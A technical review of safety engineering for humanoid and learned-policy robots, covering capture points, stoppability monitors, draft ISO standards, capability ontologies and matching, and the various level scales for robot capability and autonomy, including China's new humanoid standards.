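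Here $x$ is the position of the robot's centre of mass, $v$ its speed, $h$ its height above the floor and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. The result is the capture point, the place where the robot must put its foot to come to rest. If the centre of mass is 0.65 m above the floor, the capture point is 13 cm ahead of it at 0.5 m/s, 26 cm ahead at 1 m/s and 64 cm ahead at 2.5 m/s. The robot can stop without another step only if the capture point is within the area its feet already cover. At high speed, the point may be beyond the leg's reach.

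The light curtain's distance therefore has to allow for the phase of the step in which the robot takes longest to stop. Braking too hard can tip the robot over, so shortening the stopping time to move the curtain closer may make a fall more likely. The robot can also fall after it has stopped if the software crashes or a motor reaches its limit.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely from its current state. They define the stoppability of a state $x$ as

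$$V(x) = \Pr(\text{safe standing pose within } T_{\max} \mid \text{stop begins in } x)$$

where the robot must not fall, hit anything it should not touch or exceed a joint limit on the way. The state counts as stoppable if $V(x)$ reaches a chosen threshold. The network can warn that a stop would fail, and it can also trigger a stop while one is still possible.

To obtain training data, the researchers recorded a robot taking an object from a conveyor, carrying it away and putting it down. They recreated individual moments from these recordings in a simulator, triggered a stop at each one and noted whether it succeeded. The robot can stop easily from most moments, so the method collects extra examples where the network's predictions have been poor. With 7,339 examples, the network recognised 87.9 percent of the simulated states from which the robot could not stop successfully. Uniform sampling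 reached 89.2 percent but needed 12,564 examples.

Most failures in the simulator were collisions rather than falls. The robot's legs stood still, but its upper body hit something as the arms moved to their stopping pose. The stop policy does not take the surroundings into account, so it can swing an arm into the conveyor, or presumably into a person. For its communication-loss trials, the Siemens study reports only whether the robot stayed upright.

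On five new recordings from a real G1, the network recognised 94.1 percent of the unstoppable states. It also misclassified 30 percent of the stoppable states as unstoppable, so a robot that relied on it would often stop unnecessarily. In simulation, when the floor had more grip than in training, the recognition rate fell from 88.8 to 74.7 percent, because the feet no longer slipped slightly and the robot tipped over them.

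With a stricter threshold, the network recognised more than 99 percent of the unstoppable states in simulation, and Sun and colleagues wrongly conclude that this satisfies SIL 2. SIL 2 allows a rarely demanded function to fail on up to one demand in a hundred, but the 99 percent is the share of simulated states that the network classified correctly, not the share of real stops that succeeded. SIL 2 also requires failure rates for the hardware and a controlled development process. Three of the researchers later worked on the Siemens study, which states that such a monitor does not by itself provide a PFHD.

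*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that uses a prediction to choose between stopping upright and falling in a controlled way. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and another how close the robot is to falling. The robot tries to stop upright only if both estimates have been favourable for the last five readings (a tenth of a second). Otherwise, its motors only dampen its movement as it sinks to the floor.

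The learned stop policy succeeded in 96.4 percent of 179,650 simulated attempts to stop, which began in poses from recorded human movements. At speeds below 2 m/s, the success rate stayed above 94 percent. It dropped between 2 and 3 m/s, about where a short leg can no longer reach the capture point in the pendulum model.

In a separate set of 16,161 simulated stops, the rule for choosing between an upright stop and a controlled fall wrongly approved only 31 of the 797 upright stops that would have failed. But it also rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded, so two thirds of the controlled falls were unnecessary. That may still be a good trade if a controlled fall is much less dangerous than a failed stop, but Long and colleagues leave the design of such a fall to others.

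They also tested the system on a real G1, triggering stops at risky moments of five recorded movements. For the most difficult movement, 28 of 30 stops failed, roughly as predicted in simulation. For the three easiest, 5 of 90 failed. The test is partly circular because the researchers did not log the robot's pose and instead inferred the falls from the networks' own readings.

Converting either monitor's accuracy into a PFHD requires knowing how often the robot will be unable to stop safely when a stop is demanded, and that changes with the task, the floor and the load. A rough calculation puts the success rates far from the usual bands. If people trigger one stop an hour and one stop in a thousand ends in a fall, the robot falls 10⁻³ times an hour, ten times the upper limit for PL a. To stay within PL d at the same rate of stops, it could fall in no more than one stop in a million.

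### Measures of balance

Prather and Keller argue that PL and SIL alone are a poor fit for balance, because a humanoid can fall while every component works as designed, for instance when somebody pushes it too hard. The car industry has a separate standard for such cases, ISO 21448, which deals with functions that are inadequate even without a fault. The study group recommends similar analysis for humanoids, together with standard tests of stability:

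| Proposed test | What the robot does | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Static balance | Holds a pose while testers push or pull it | Largest force withstood, recovery time |
| Walking | Crosses slopes, uneven ground and obstacles | Speed, stumbles, falls |
| Load carrying | Carries loads of different size and weight | Largest load, fall rate |
| Manipulation | Picks, places or assembles objects | Accuracy, stability margin |
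| Fall recovery | Falls or loses its balance on purpose | Impact force, recovery rate |
| Human interaction | Hands over objects or guides a person | Contact force, stability margin |

The proposal sets no pass marks. Prather and Keller acknowledge that there are far more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone can test, and that good test results do not prove that a robot will perform well at work. They therefore want measures that a robot can compute during any task. Existing measures, such as the capture point, mostly describe the robot's current state, but a safety function would need to predict whether the next planned movement will make the robot lose its balance.

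They give an example of a possible safety rule, based on a zone around the robot. The zone's radius equals the robot's height, and its shape changes with the robot's speed. If a person enters the zone, the robot puts both feet down and stays almost motionless, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person. Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall releases about 1,100 J. That is more than 2,000 times the 0.49 J limit the Korean motor factory used for a hand, so force limits designed for arms are of little help when a humanoid falls.

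### The first standard for balancing robots

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial humanoids. BSI explains that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots, ISO 13482, does not apply to industrial sites. ISO is therefore developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The new standard covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access.

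The draft does not cover household robots, remote-controlled robots, or hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A knife in the gripper might count as such a load, but this is unclear from the published scope. A second part will cover complete applications.

ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다* (2026). The standard reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reported that it was still under committee review in September, with a vote by ISO's member countries to follow. Publication is planned for about May 2028. DIN lists a European version as in preparation, and the Serbian standards institute ISS links that version to the Machinery Regulation. The regulation applies from January 2027,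 so for more than a year manufacturers will have to justify a humanoid's balance without a dedicated standard. The testing company SGS-TÜV Saar already assesses humanoids using ISO 12100, IEC 61508 and ISO 13849.

### What a humanoid maker's rating covers

Agility has published a performance level for Digit's onboard safety controller, whose functions meet PL d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Digit also has a Category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled stop. The rating of the controller's functions does not show how often Digit stays upright while braking, or what posture it is in when the power goes off.

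The company's practice fits this narrow reading. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* explains that the new controller and stop were not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so every Digit in the field works behind physical barriers. Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told ITPro in *Can robots work safely alongside humans?* that no humanoid was certified to work outside a protected area.

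In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, a robot designed to work without barriers. It uses cameras and AI to detect people, and it walks around them, stops or sits down. A separate safety controller triggers these responses if somebody comes too close. Sitting down is a sensible response to the power problem, because a seated robot has less far to fall. But the protection now depends on learned perception, which would probably be at usage level A1 in TR 5469 if no conventional sensor provides the same protection.

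TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5, l'umanoide Agility che lavora senza recinzioni* reports Agility's claim that Digit 5 has passed an independent assessment, aligned with US workplace-safety rules, on a customer's production line. The claim may refer to an earlier Digit, since early access to Digit 5 starts only in 2027. Passing such an assessment would not by itself establish a performance level for the robot's balance. Agility expects a CE mark for Digit 5 and plans general availability by the end of 2027, which is several months before the target date for ISO 25785-1.

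## Shared vocabularies and machine-readable descriptions of robot abilities

ISO's standards for arms, service robots and balancing robots share a vocabulary, ISO 8373, so a term such as "mobile manipulator" means the same in each. The current edition is *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021). Voting on a draft of the next edition closed on 1 May 2026, but ISO had not published the new edition by late 2026. The draft has precise terms for a robot's mechanics and for the programs people write, but hardly any for behaviour a robot has learned.

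Researchers and standards bodies have also developed machine-readable descriptions of robot abilities, so that a planning system can search for a robot that suits a job. These descriptions work well for programmed functions, whose limits an engineer can list, but they are much harder to write for learned policies.

### Two programs in one network

ISO's draft *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism" with a degree of autonomy, and distinguishes its control program from its task program. The control program "defines the capabilities, actions and responses" of the robot. It usually exists before installation, and afterwards only the manufacturer can modify it. A task programmer writes the task program, which contains the motion instructions for a specific job. In a conventional packing arm, the control program computes how to move the joints from one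 position to the next, while the task program lists the positions of the boxes and the bin.

A VLA does not fit this division, because the same parameters determine what the arm can do and which movements it makes on a given job. The instruction "clear the table" names the task but does not specify any motions, so it is at most a small part of a task program. If the customer retrains the policy to use a new bin, the purpose is the same as when a technician edits a task program, but retraining can also change how the arm grasps every other object. In the draft's terms, the customer has modified the control program, which only the manufacturer is supposed to be able to do.

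Two other definitions depend on the task program. The operational space is the part of the restricted space that the robot uses for all the motions in the task program. Program verification means running the task program to confirm the robot's path. A learned policy can produce a different path in each scene, so a run shows only the path for the scene tested. The engineer therefore has no reliable operational space and has to plan for the whole restricted space, which limiting devices enforce.

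The draft's index has no entry for capability, skill, policy, learning or training. The nearest term is teach programming, which includes programming a task with algorithms that use sensor data. A short training session on the customer's own arm might count as teach programming, but the term hardly fits a VLA that learned mostly from recordings of other robots.

### Accuracy, repeatability and load

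Robot data sheets usually state how precisely an arm moves. ISO's draft defines pose accuracy as the difference between a commanded pose (a position and orientation) and the average of the poses the arm actually reaches. For a position along one axis, with command $x_c$ and $n$ attained positions $x_i$, this is

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - x_c\right|$$

Pose repeatability is how closely the attained poses agree with each other. The definitions of pose accuracy and pose repeatability both require the arm to approach from the same direction each time. If the command is 500.00 mm and the arm stops at 500.28, 500.30 and 500.32 mm, it is 0.30 mm off on average but repeats to within 0.02 mm of that average. A technician who teaches positions by guiding the arm needs good repeatability more than good accuracy, because a constant offset affects teaching and playback equally.

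Measuring repeatability requires giving the arm the same command every time. The draft defines a command pose as one that the task program specifies, but a policy that computes new movements from every few camera images has no such pose. Many VLAs output small gripper movements that an ordinary controller carries out, so a tester can still measure how closely the arm follows them. The result describes the motors and the controller, so it stays valid if the owner installs a different policy, but it doesn't show that the policy sends the gripper to the right place. If a policy outputs motor torques directly, there is no commanded pose at this level either.

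Measuring how much a gripper's position varies between trials cannot replace measuring task success. A tester could put a mug in the same spot ten times and record where the gripper closes. If the policy grasps the handle five times and the rim five times, the positions may differ by 8 cm even though every grasp succeeds. Another policy might close the gripper within the same millimetre all ten times and miss the mug each time.

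Rated load is easier to carry over. It is the maximum load at the arm's mounting surface that does not degrade any performance specification under normal operating conditions. The gripper counts towards it, so an arm rated for 5 kg with a 1.2 kg gripper can handle objects of about 3.8 kg, or less if they stick out far from the wrist. The figure does not depend on the policy, but it does not show that the policy can handle that load. An arm that grips a 3 kg box by one flap may drop it even if the weight is well within the rated load.

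The draft's examples of "normal operating conditions" are temperature, humidity, the power supply and electromagnetic fields. They do not include lighting, clutter or the kinds of object on the table, which can affect a camera-based policy more than humidity does. A supplier who states only normal operating conditions has therefore not yet specified an operating domain.

### Ontologies for robots

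An ontology is a machine-readable set of concepts and relations from which software can draw conclusions. If an ontology includes the rule that every mobile manipulator has a mobile platform, and a supplier registers a machine as a mobile manipulator, the software can conclude that the machine can travel.

IEEE (2015) published a core ontology for robotics and automation, CORA, as standard 1872. It defines the terms robot, robot group and robot system, and supporting ontologies add concepts such as position, orientation and robot parts. IEEE made the standard inactive on 26 March 2026. An extension for autonomous robots, standard 1872.2 from 2021, also covers the environment, interaction and communication. *A Capability and Skill Model for Heterogeneous Autonomous Robots* (Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Fay, 2022) calls this extension a sound foundation but too abstract to use in practice. It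 also reports that IEEE had made public only the parts of the ontology printed in the standard.

The newest standard in the family, 1872.1, is still active. IEEE (2024) describes it as an ontology for representing and communicating knowledge about tasks, including how planners divide a task into levels. A guide to using it in practice is due in December 2026, according to the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society's *Industry Activities*.

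*Can I do it* (2024) describes an earlier task ontology that extends CORA. A capability breaks a task into an ordered series of more detailed tasks, and other capabilities break those down until only single actions remain. The robot executes each action with one of its behaviours. For example, "clear the table" might become "move the box", then "close the gripper", which the robot could do quickly or gently depending on the behaviour. The paper notes that hardly anyone has worked on connecting outside conditions to the robot's internal configuration and updating that connection from sensor readings. This is a serious gap for learned policies, whose abilities depend heavily on what the camera shows.

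### Capabilities, skills and services

Manufacturing researchers have come closer to descriptions that a factory can use. *A Reference Model for Common Understanding of Capabilities and Skills in Manufacturing* (Köcher, Belyaev and colleagues, 2022) presents a model from a working group of Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German initiative for networked production. In this model, a capability describes a function and its effect, such as drilling a hole of a certain depth in a certain material, without specifying how a machine carries it out. A skill is the executable program that performs the function. A service adds commercial details such as price and delivery date, so that one company can offer the function to another.

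A production planner can therefore work with capabilities and leave the choice of skill for later. A suction gripper and a two-finger gripper may both offer the capability "pick" but use different programs to carry it out. Every skill has an interface through which other software sets parameters, starts the skill and monitors its state. Vieira da Silva and colleagues extended the model to mobile robots and drones, whose descriptions must also include the robot's position and environmental features such as no-fly zones.

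Köcher and colleagues write capabilities in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for logical statements. Their example is a drilling function with a maximum depth of 15 mm. In the same notation, an offer to pick up objects of up to 2 kg and a request to pick up a 1.5 kg box look like this, with masses in kilograms:

```
Offer:    Picking and (objectMass some decimal[<=2.0])
Request:  Picking and (objectMass value 1.5)
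```

To match them, a program called a reasoner combines the two statements and checks whether anything could satisfy both. Picking a 1.5 kg object does, so the offer matches. A request for 3 kg should fail, but it does so only if the ontology also states that an object has exactly one mass. Without that statement, OWL allows an object to weigh both 1 kg and 3 kg, and the reasoner accepts the request. OWL treats anything the ontology does not rule out as possible, and Köcher and colleagues recommend adding statements to close such gaps.

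The test checks for overlap, which is too weak for a safety engineer. Suppose a process involves boxes of 1 to 3 kg. This range overlaps with the offer between 1 and 2 kg, so the reasoner reports a match even though the arm cannot lift the heaviest boxes. The engineer needs to know whether the offer covers the whole request, which a reasoner can test by checking whether every operation that satisfies the request also satisfies the offer.

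| Request | Overlap | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Box of 1.5 kg | Match | Match |
| Box of 3 kg | No match | No match |
| Boxes of 1 to 3 kg | Match | No match |
| Knife of 0.2 kg | Match | Match |

The knife passes both tests because it weighs less than 2 kg and the offer does not restrict the type of object. For the reasoner to reject the knife, the supplier can restrict the offer to cardboard boxes, and the ontology must state that no knife is a cardboard box. With the containment test, the reasoner then also rejects any request that omits the type of object, which is a sensible default near people.

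After a match, the planning software can run two more checks on the skill. A feasibility check determines in advance whether the skill can run with the chosen parameters, such as whether the arm can reach a box on the top shelf. A precondition check, run just before the skill starts, might confirm that the gripper is attached and the box has arrived. For a programmed skill, an engineer can derive both checks from the program and the arm's geometry.

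### Module descriptions with a safety field

The ISO 22166 series is meant to let makers of service robots combine grippers, cameras, navigation programs and other modules from different suppliers. ISO's *Robotics — Modularity for service robots — Part 201* (2024) sets out what a module's description contains. The final draft lists 17 items, including the manufacturer, the inputs and outputs, the "services (capabilities)" and a field for safety and security.

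In the safety field, the supplier gives a performance level from ISO 13849-1 and a security level from 0 to 4, where 0 means the module has no security measures. For a module with several safety functions, the final draft of ISO's *Robotics — Modularity for service robots — Part 201* (2023) requires one level for the whole module. The supplier obtains this level by combining the individual levels or by validating the overall function. A single level makes modules easier to compare but does not show which function is the weak one.

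Part 202, from March 2025, applies the scheme to software modules, which would include a learned policy sold as a program. ISO calls the result a digital datasheet and states that Part 202 is not a safety standard. The safety field is optional in Part 202, although the final draft of Part 201 marked it as mandatory for software modules. The required properties cover the operating system, the compiler and the timing, such as whether the program has to meet hard deadlines. Suppliers can add other properties, such as the objects used in training, but each may name and measure them differently. The description must stay the same while the module runs, so it would become outdated if a policy kept learning.

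"Capability" means something different in each of these schemes, and something else in economics. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, used a language model to condense 78 documents into 16 robot capabilities, such as "grasping and handling" and "terrain-based locomotion". They wanted to estimate which jobs robots could affect, and deliberately left out technical readiness and safety.

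| Scheme | Meaning of "capability" |
|---|---|
| ISO 8373 draft | Undefined, but the control program determines it |
| Task ontology based on CORA | An ordered series of smaller tasks |
| Capability-skill-service model | A function, described without its implementation |
| ISO 22166 | An interface through which modules use functions |
| Sartor and colleagues | A broad type of robot function |

A supplier can therefore list "pick" as a capability under ISO 22166 because other software can call a function of that name, even if the arm drops every second box. A buyer who understands "capability" as the manufacturing researchers do would expect the arm to pick boxes successfully.

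### Where matching breaks for a learned policy

A programmed picking skill might require an open gripper, a box within reach and a mass of no more than 2 kg. An engineer can find these preconditions in the code, and the skill will normally work if all of them hold. A learned policy has no such list, and whether it grasps a box may depend on the colour of the table, the angle of the camera, the shadow of a passing worker or the wording of the instruction. Its developers can write down the conditions they know about, but they can't show that they have found them all.

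The edge of the ability is also statistical. If $s(x)$ is the probability that the policy succeeds in situation $x$, a supplier can choose a required success rate $\tau$ and claim the capability wherever

$$s(x) \geq \tau$$

The situation $x$ includes the object, its position, the light and everything else in view, whereas "up to 2 kg" limits only the mass. Suppose an arm succeeds with 99 percent of cardboard boxes and 70 percent of bags made of clear film. If nine out of ten objects in the supplier's test were boxes, the average success rate is 96 percent. A reasoner that searches for a picking skill with at least 95 percent success would select this arm for a job with only bags, where it fails three times in ten.

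Describing boxes and bags separately solves this case, but only because somebody noticed the difference. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) explains that modern policies are opaque, which makes it hard to tell whether the training data covered a robot's current situation. Even if it did, the data may contain too few similar examples for the policy to be reliable.

These uncertainties compound when a planner links several skills. In a logical description, the result of one skill ("the object is in the gripper") fulfils the precondition of the next. If each of five learned skills succeeds 98 percent of the time and their failures are independent, the sequence succeeds only $0.98^5$, or about 90 percent, of the time. Failures are often not independent. For example, a crooked grasp counts as a success for the picking skill but makes the box harder to place.

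Matching also cannot reveal abilities that the description omits. A VLA may have learned to pick up knives without anyone intending it to, so a description that doesn't mention knives is no evidence that the VLA won't pick them up.

### Attempts to describe learned skills

One recent approach replaces formal descriptions with ordinary text. In *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills*, Vieira da Silva, Köcher and Gehlhoff (2025) used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside functions. They wrote short explanations of three functions in a laboratory factory: calculating a drill's speed, drilling, and moving workpieces with a mobile robot. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then used the explanations to plan the work.

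The model completed all four test scenarios. When a workpiece was at the wrong station, the model had the robot fetch it before drilling. When a user requested an unsupported drill diameter, the function returned an error and the model prompted the user for another value. When a user entered "stainless steel" and the table listed only "stainless", the model tried the shorter name and continued, where a strict matcher would have stopped. That substitution was correct, but a similar one between two materials or two objects could be wrong, and four scenarios are too few for a good estimate of how often that would happen. Vieira da Silva and colleagues leave reliability as an open question.

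The functions in this test were conventional, so only the matching relied on a learned model. The design suggests where to put safety limits. A function can enforce a maximum diameter in its own code, whatever the language model requests, but a rule about the order of functions, such as drilling only after clamping, exists only as text that the model has to interpret correctly.

*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) adds to the formal description. Its contract for a grasping module has preconditions (the gripper is open and the object is less than 1 m away) and a guaranteed result (the object is in the gripper). It also specifies the sensors and computing power the module needs and how close to people it may work. After a failure, the contract allows up to three new grasps before a person has to take over.

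Their example of a learned skill shows why the additions are necessary. A developer replaces the module's grasp planner with one based on machine learning. The inputs stay the same, so the new planner passes an ordinary compatibility check. But it needs a graphics processor, tries a different grasp after a failure instead of squeezing harder, and has not gone through a safety review. A contract that records these changes can block the upgrade until someone has dealt with them.

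Qin and colleagues tested their checker on documented faults in robot software, using contracts they reconstructed from the modules' published interfaces. It predicted 10 of 32 faults in one collection and 10 of 16 in another, while the best conventional checks found at most 19 percent. It raised no false alarms on combinations known to work. Most of its advantage came from detecting conflicts over shared hardware, such as two programs steering the same wheels, and interfaces a developer had renamed.

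The parts most relevant to safety have the least evidence behind them. The collections contained no faults caused by missing permissions, and the checker predicted neither of the two faults in how modules recover from failure. The contracts also do not certify that a module's results are correct. If someone wrote in a contract that the learned planner guarantees a grasp, the checker would accept this as true.

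Other researchers give a learned policy the same kind of interface as a programmed skill. *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) gives a software agent a catalogue of policies that no longer change. Each policy has a fixed list of arguments and a record of its "measured support", which the agent must read before first using the policy. The agent must state its intention through these arguments rather than in free text. If the only permitted objects are three types of box, the agent cannot ask for a knife, although the policy may still grasp one lying on a box.

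*DynaHarness* (2026) treats the VLA π0.5 as one capability alongside programmed skills and applies the same rules to both. The system sends a command to the robot only if it can determine the command's parameters and confirm its preconditions. It runs a safety check 50 times a second during the movement and also records the commands it refused. The preconditions can stop the VLA from starting without a visible target, but they do not show whether the VLA will succeed when the target is visible.

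The policy can also output predictions about its own progress. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes learned skills that output their movements together with the conditions predicted to hold at each moment, such as "the box is in the gripper". A conventional planner uses these predictions to choose the next action and updates them as new images arrive. The predictions come from the same images as the movements, so one visual error can affect both. If the policy misclassifies a fold in the film as the edge of a bag, it may close the gripper on nothing and still output that the grasp succeeded. The planner therefore needs a separate measurement, such as a reading from the gripper's force sensor, to check whether the bag is there.

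## Scales that grade robots by capability, autonomy or trust

Few buyers will read a full capability contract for every robot on the market. Since 2025, research groups, standards bodies and at least one company have proposed scales that sum up a robot, or one use of a robot, in a few levels. Many borrow from SAE J3016, the 0-to-5 scale for driving automation published by the engineering association SAE International.

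These scales use similar-looking levels to grade different things. Some grade how much variation a robot can cope with, others how much it does without a person, and others how good the evidence is for trusting it with a task. None of them replaces a performance level, so a robot at the top of any of them may still have a protective stop whose performance level nobody has assessed.

### Capability: the Humanoid Capabilities Navigator

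Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for production engineering, built its scale for companies that want to know which jobs a humanoid could do. *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (Jordan, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) sorts 18 capabilities into four domains: six in mobility and locomotion, five in manipulation, five in cognition, and two in safety and security. At Level 0, the robot lacks a capability or has only a static version that cannot handle variation. At Level 4, the capability works reliably in unknown and disturbed conditions, about as well as a person's or better. The white paper calls this level "technically visionary". The steps between levels represent qualitative changes, such as more autonomy, rather than equal gains in performance.

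An analyst starts from the job and decides, for each capability it needs, the lowest level that would be enough. The highest of these requirements $r_i$ then becomes the requirement for the whole domain:

$$R_{\text{domain}} = \max_i r_i$$

Jordan and colleagues justify this rule by the fact that one immature capability can make a whole job impossible. They applied it to four jobs:

| Job | Mobility | Manipulation | Cognition | Safety and security |
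|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck loading and unloading | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Order picking | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine tending | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Basic maintenance | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In a truck, the robot lifts boxes of 5 to 15 kg that may be wet, deformed or about to slip. The light is often poor and the floor uneven, and people work in the same space. A machine-tending robot handles known parts in a fixed order, so Level 2 is enough everywhere.

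Taking the highest level works for summarizing a job's requirements, but it would be misleading as a summary of a robot's capabilities. The five manipulation capabilities are force perception, grasp planning, execution, coordination with other robots, and the handling of doors, levers and other jointed objects. If a job requires levels 1, 4, 2, 0 and 1 in these, its domain requirement is 4. A robot with exactly those levels can do the job. Another robot with levels 4, 1, 4, 4 and 4 also has a highest level of 4, but it cannot plan the grasps the job requires. Using the lowest level doesn't work either, because the suitable robot would get a 0. The analyst has to check that the robot's level $c_i$ is at least the required level $r_i$ for each of the five capabilities.

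One assumption can also change a domain's result. The description of truck unloading begins with opening the doors, but under the listed assumptions, human workers open the truck. The robot needs to handle doors only in the first case. Safety is rated Level 4 because the loads are heavy and people are close by, so a fence across the loading dock would presumably lower the rating without any change to the robot.

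Fraunhofer IPA also rated a Unitree G1. A press text from Fraunhofer HNFIZ, the Fraunhofer centre in Heilbronn, reports considerable progress in mobility and a large need for development in other areas. Jordan and colleagues write that Unitree sells the G1 with controllers for walking and balance and leaves most of the rest to the application's developer. The G1 in the Siemens cell, which has added software and a safety controller, would therefore get a different profile from the G1 as sold. The white paper also advises buyers to check availability separately, for instance the mean time between failures, so a high level does not mean that a robot can work all day.

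### Safety as a capability that matures

Of all the Navigator's parts, its treatment of safety fits functional safety least. It grades "human-centered safety", the ability to prevent harm to people, by how autonomously the robot prevents hazardous situations and how far ahead it anticipates them. A light curtain that opens two contactors does not anticipate hazards and reacts to every interruption in the same way, so by the Navigator's general definition it is a static implementation at or near Level 0. Yet the Siemens emergency stop, which is just as simple, achieves PL e. A neural network that predicts where a worker will walk next would get a high level on the Navigator even if nobody could state its failure rate.

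In functional safety, a simple stop is preferable because an engineer can calculate its probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFHD), and each added layer of prediction makes that calculation harder. A company that treated the Navigator's safety levels as a purchasing target could therefore buy a robot whose safety is harder to verify.

The Fraunhofer approach has some merit for humanoids, though. Its definition of safety includes objects that the robot drops during an emergency stop, and it connects safety with balance and payload. A walking robot needs some ability to reach a safe state, as the G1's stop function shows. The levels could be useful for describing which protective behaviours a job requires, provided that someone then asks for the performance level of each one.

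A smaller problem is that combining safety and security in one domain can hide which of them set the required level. If a job needs Level 3 protection against hackers but only Level 1 protection of people, because nobody enters the area, the domain requirement is Level 3. A reader who sees only that number may think the robot has to work around people.

### What the driving levels lose in translation

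An SAE level specifies who has to watch the road. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scale as dividing the driving task, and the responsibility for taking over when something goes wrong, between the driver and the car. At Level 2 the driver supervises all the time. At Level 3 the driver may look away under certain conditions but has to take over on request. At Level 4 the car handles problems itself within a stated operating domain.

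Wang and Sun (2025), in *Toward Embodied AGI*, propose five levels modelled on this scale, but theirs grade generality:

| Level | What the robot can do | Added requirement for the body |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | One task, also in unfamiliar surroundings | Robust |
| L2 | Sequences of known tasks | Responsive |
| L3 | Many kinds of task, but not reliably new ones | A full set of senses |
| L4 | A broad range of unseen tasks | Accurate |
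| L5 | Almost anything people need in daily life | Safe |

They placed the robots of 2025 between L1 and L2. They compare L3 with a car that drives through traffic while a person monitors it, but unlike the SAE levels for cars, their criteria for robots do not specify who does the monitoring. A warehouse manager who buys an L3 robot therefore cannot tell from the level whether an employee has to stand next to it.

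The driving scale also depends on features of driving that manipulation lacks. Yang and colleagues call the analogy "informative but incomplete". A general-purpose robot has to interpret open-ended instructions rather than perform a single task. It also has to touch objects whose weight, stiffness and surface it may not know, whereas a car mostly avoids contact. The idea of a fallback is the hardest to apply to robots. A car that cannot continue can usually slow down and pull over, but no stopping response is safe for every robot, since a robot may be balancing, holding a load or supporting a person.

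*A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assigns robots a single level, from IR-L0 to IR-L4, based on four factors: autonomy, task difficulty, adaptability to the environment, and social understanding. Welding robots are at IR-L0, cleaning robots at IR-L1, and a care robot that recognises an elderly person's mood would be at IR-L3. A robot fits this scale only if it is at the same level on all four factors. The VLA-controlled packing arm takes free-form instructions and handles unfamiliar objects, but it works in a fixed place and has no social skills, so it belongs at a different level for each factor. The criteria are descriptions without test thresholds, so two assessors could place the arm two levels apart.

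Some levels depend on how engineers built the robot. Long, Zhao and colleagues list hand-written rules and state machines under IR-L1 and deep learning under IR-L3. Yang and colleagues report that the Chinese robot maker AgiBot has a scale from G1 to G5 (unrelated to the Unitree G1) that runs from basic automation through data-driven skills to an end-to-end model. On such a scale, a company could raise its robot's level by replacing a reliable program with a neural network that does the same job less well.

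Both five-level proposals also introduce safety late. Wang and Sun's scheme does not require the body to have a mechanism for blocking dangerous intentions until L5. Long, Zhao and colleagues list safety among the technical requirements only from IR-L3 upwards. Yet an arm that can only grasp cartons is strong enough to crush a hand. Anyone who used these levels as a development plan would add protection late, after people had worked for years near machines that needed it.

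### China's levels and minimum values

China has gone furthest in turning levels for humanoids into official standards. In May 2025, the Chinese Institute of Electronics released a standard with levels L1 to L5, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). It uses 22 primary indicators to assess perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution, and interaction. Its developers took part of the grading logic from autonomous driving. The standard also sets a general safety baseline. If that baseline applies equally at every level, the standard avoids the mistake of assuming that robots become safer as they become more intelligent.

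The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has since adopted the same four dimensions. 中财网's *人形机器人标准落地 评测与数据双主线受益* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site, describes an industry standard with six levels, L0 to L5, that the ministry approved in November 2026 and that took effect immediately. Analysts it cites expect customers to favour manufacturers that can show repeatable test records for particular tasks. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) reports that a draft plan from the ministry proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028 and calls for common grading methods.

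China's first six national standards for humanoids, whose approval 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reported in October, take a different approach. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters in the newspaper Beijing Daily, presents them mainly as minimum values, which apply from 1 April 2027:

| Ability | Value |
|---|---|
| Grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% success |
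| Grasping fragile or easily deformed objects | At least 85% success |
| Top stable walking speed, flat floor, no load | At least 1 m/s |
| Moving a heavy object to a given place | 15 kg or more (recommended) |
| Extracting and combining information | At least 95% accuracy |
| Updating the robot's own joint and posture data | At least 200 times a second |
| Walking speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s (recommended) |

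The drafter, E Lei of the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, describes these values as minimum requirements. They allow a more definite conclusion than a level does. To pass the first test, a robot from any manufacturer must grasp rigid objects in at least 90% of attempts under the test conditions. That minimum is still low for a workplace, since a robot that handles 1,000 objects a day could fail 100 times a day and still comply.

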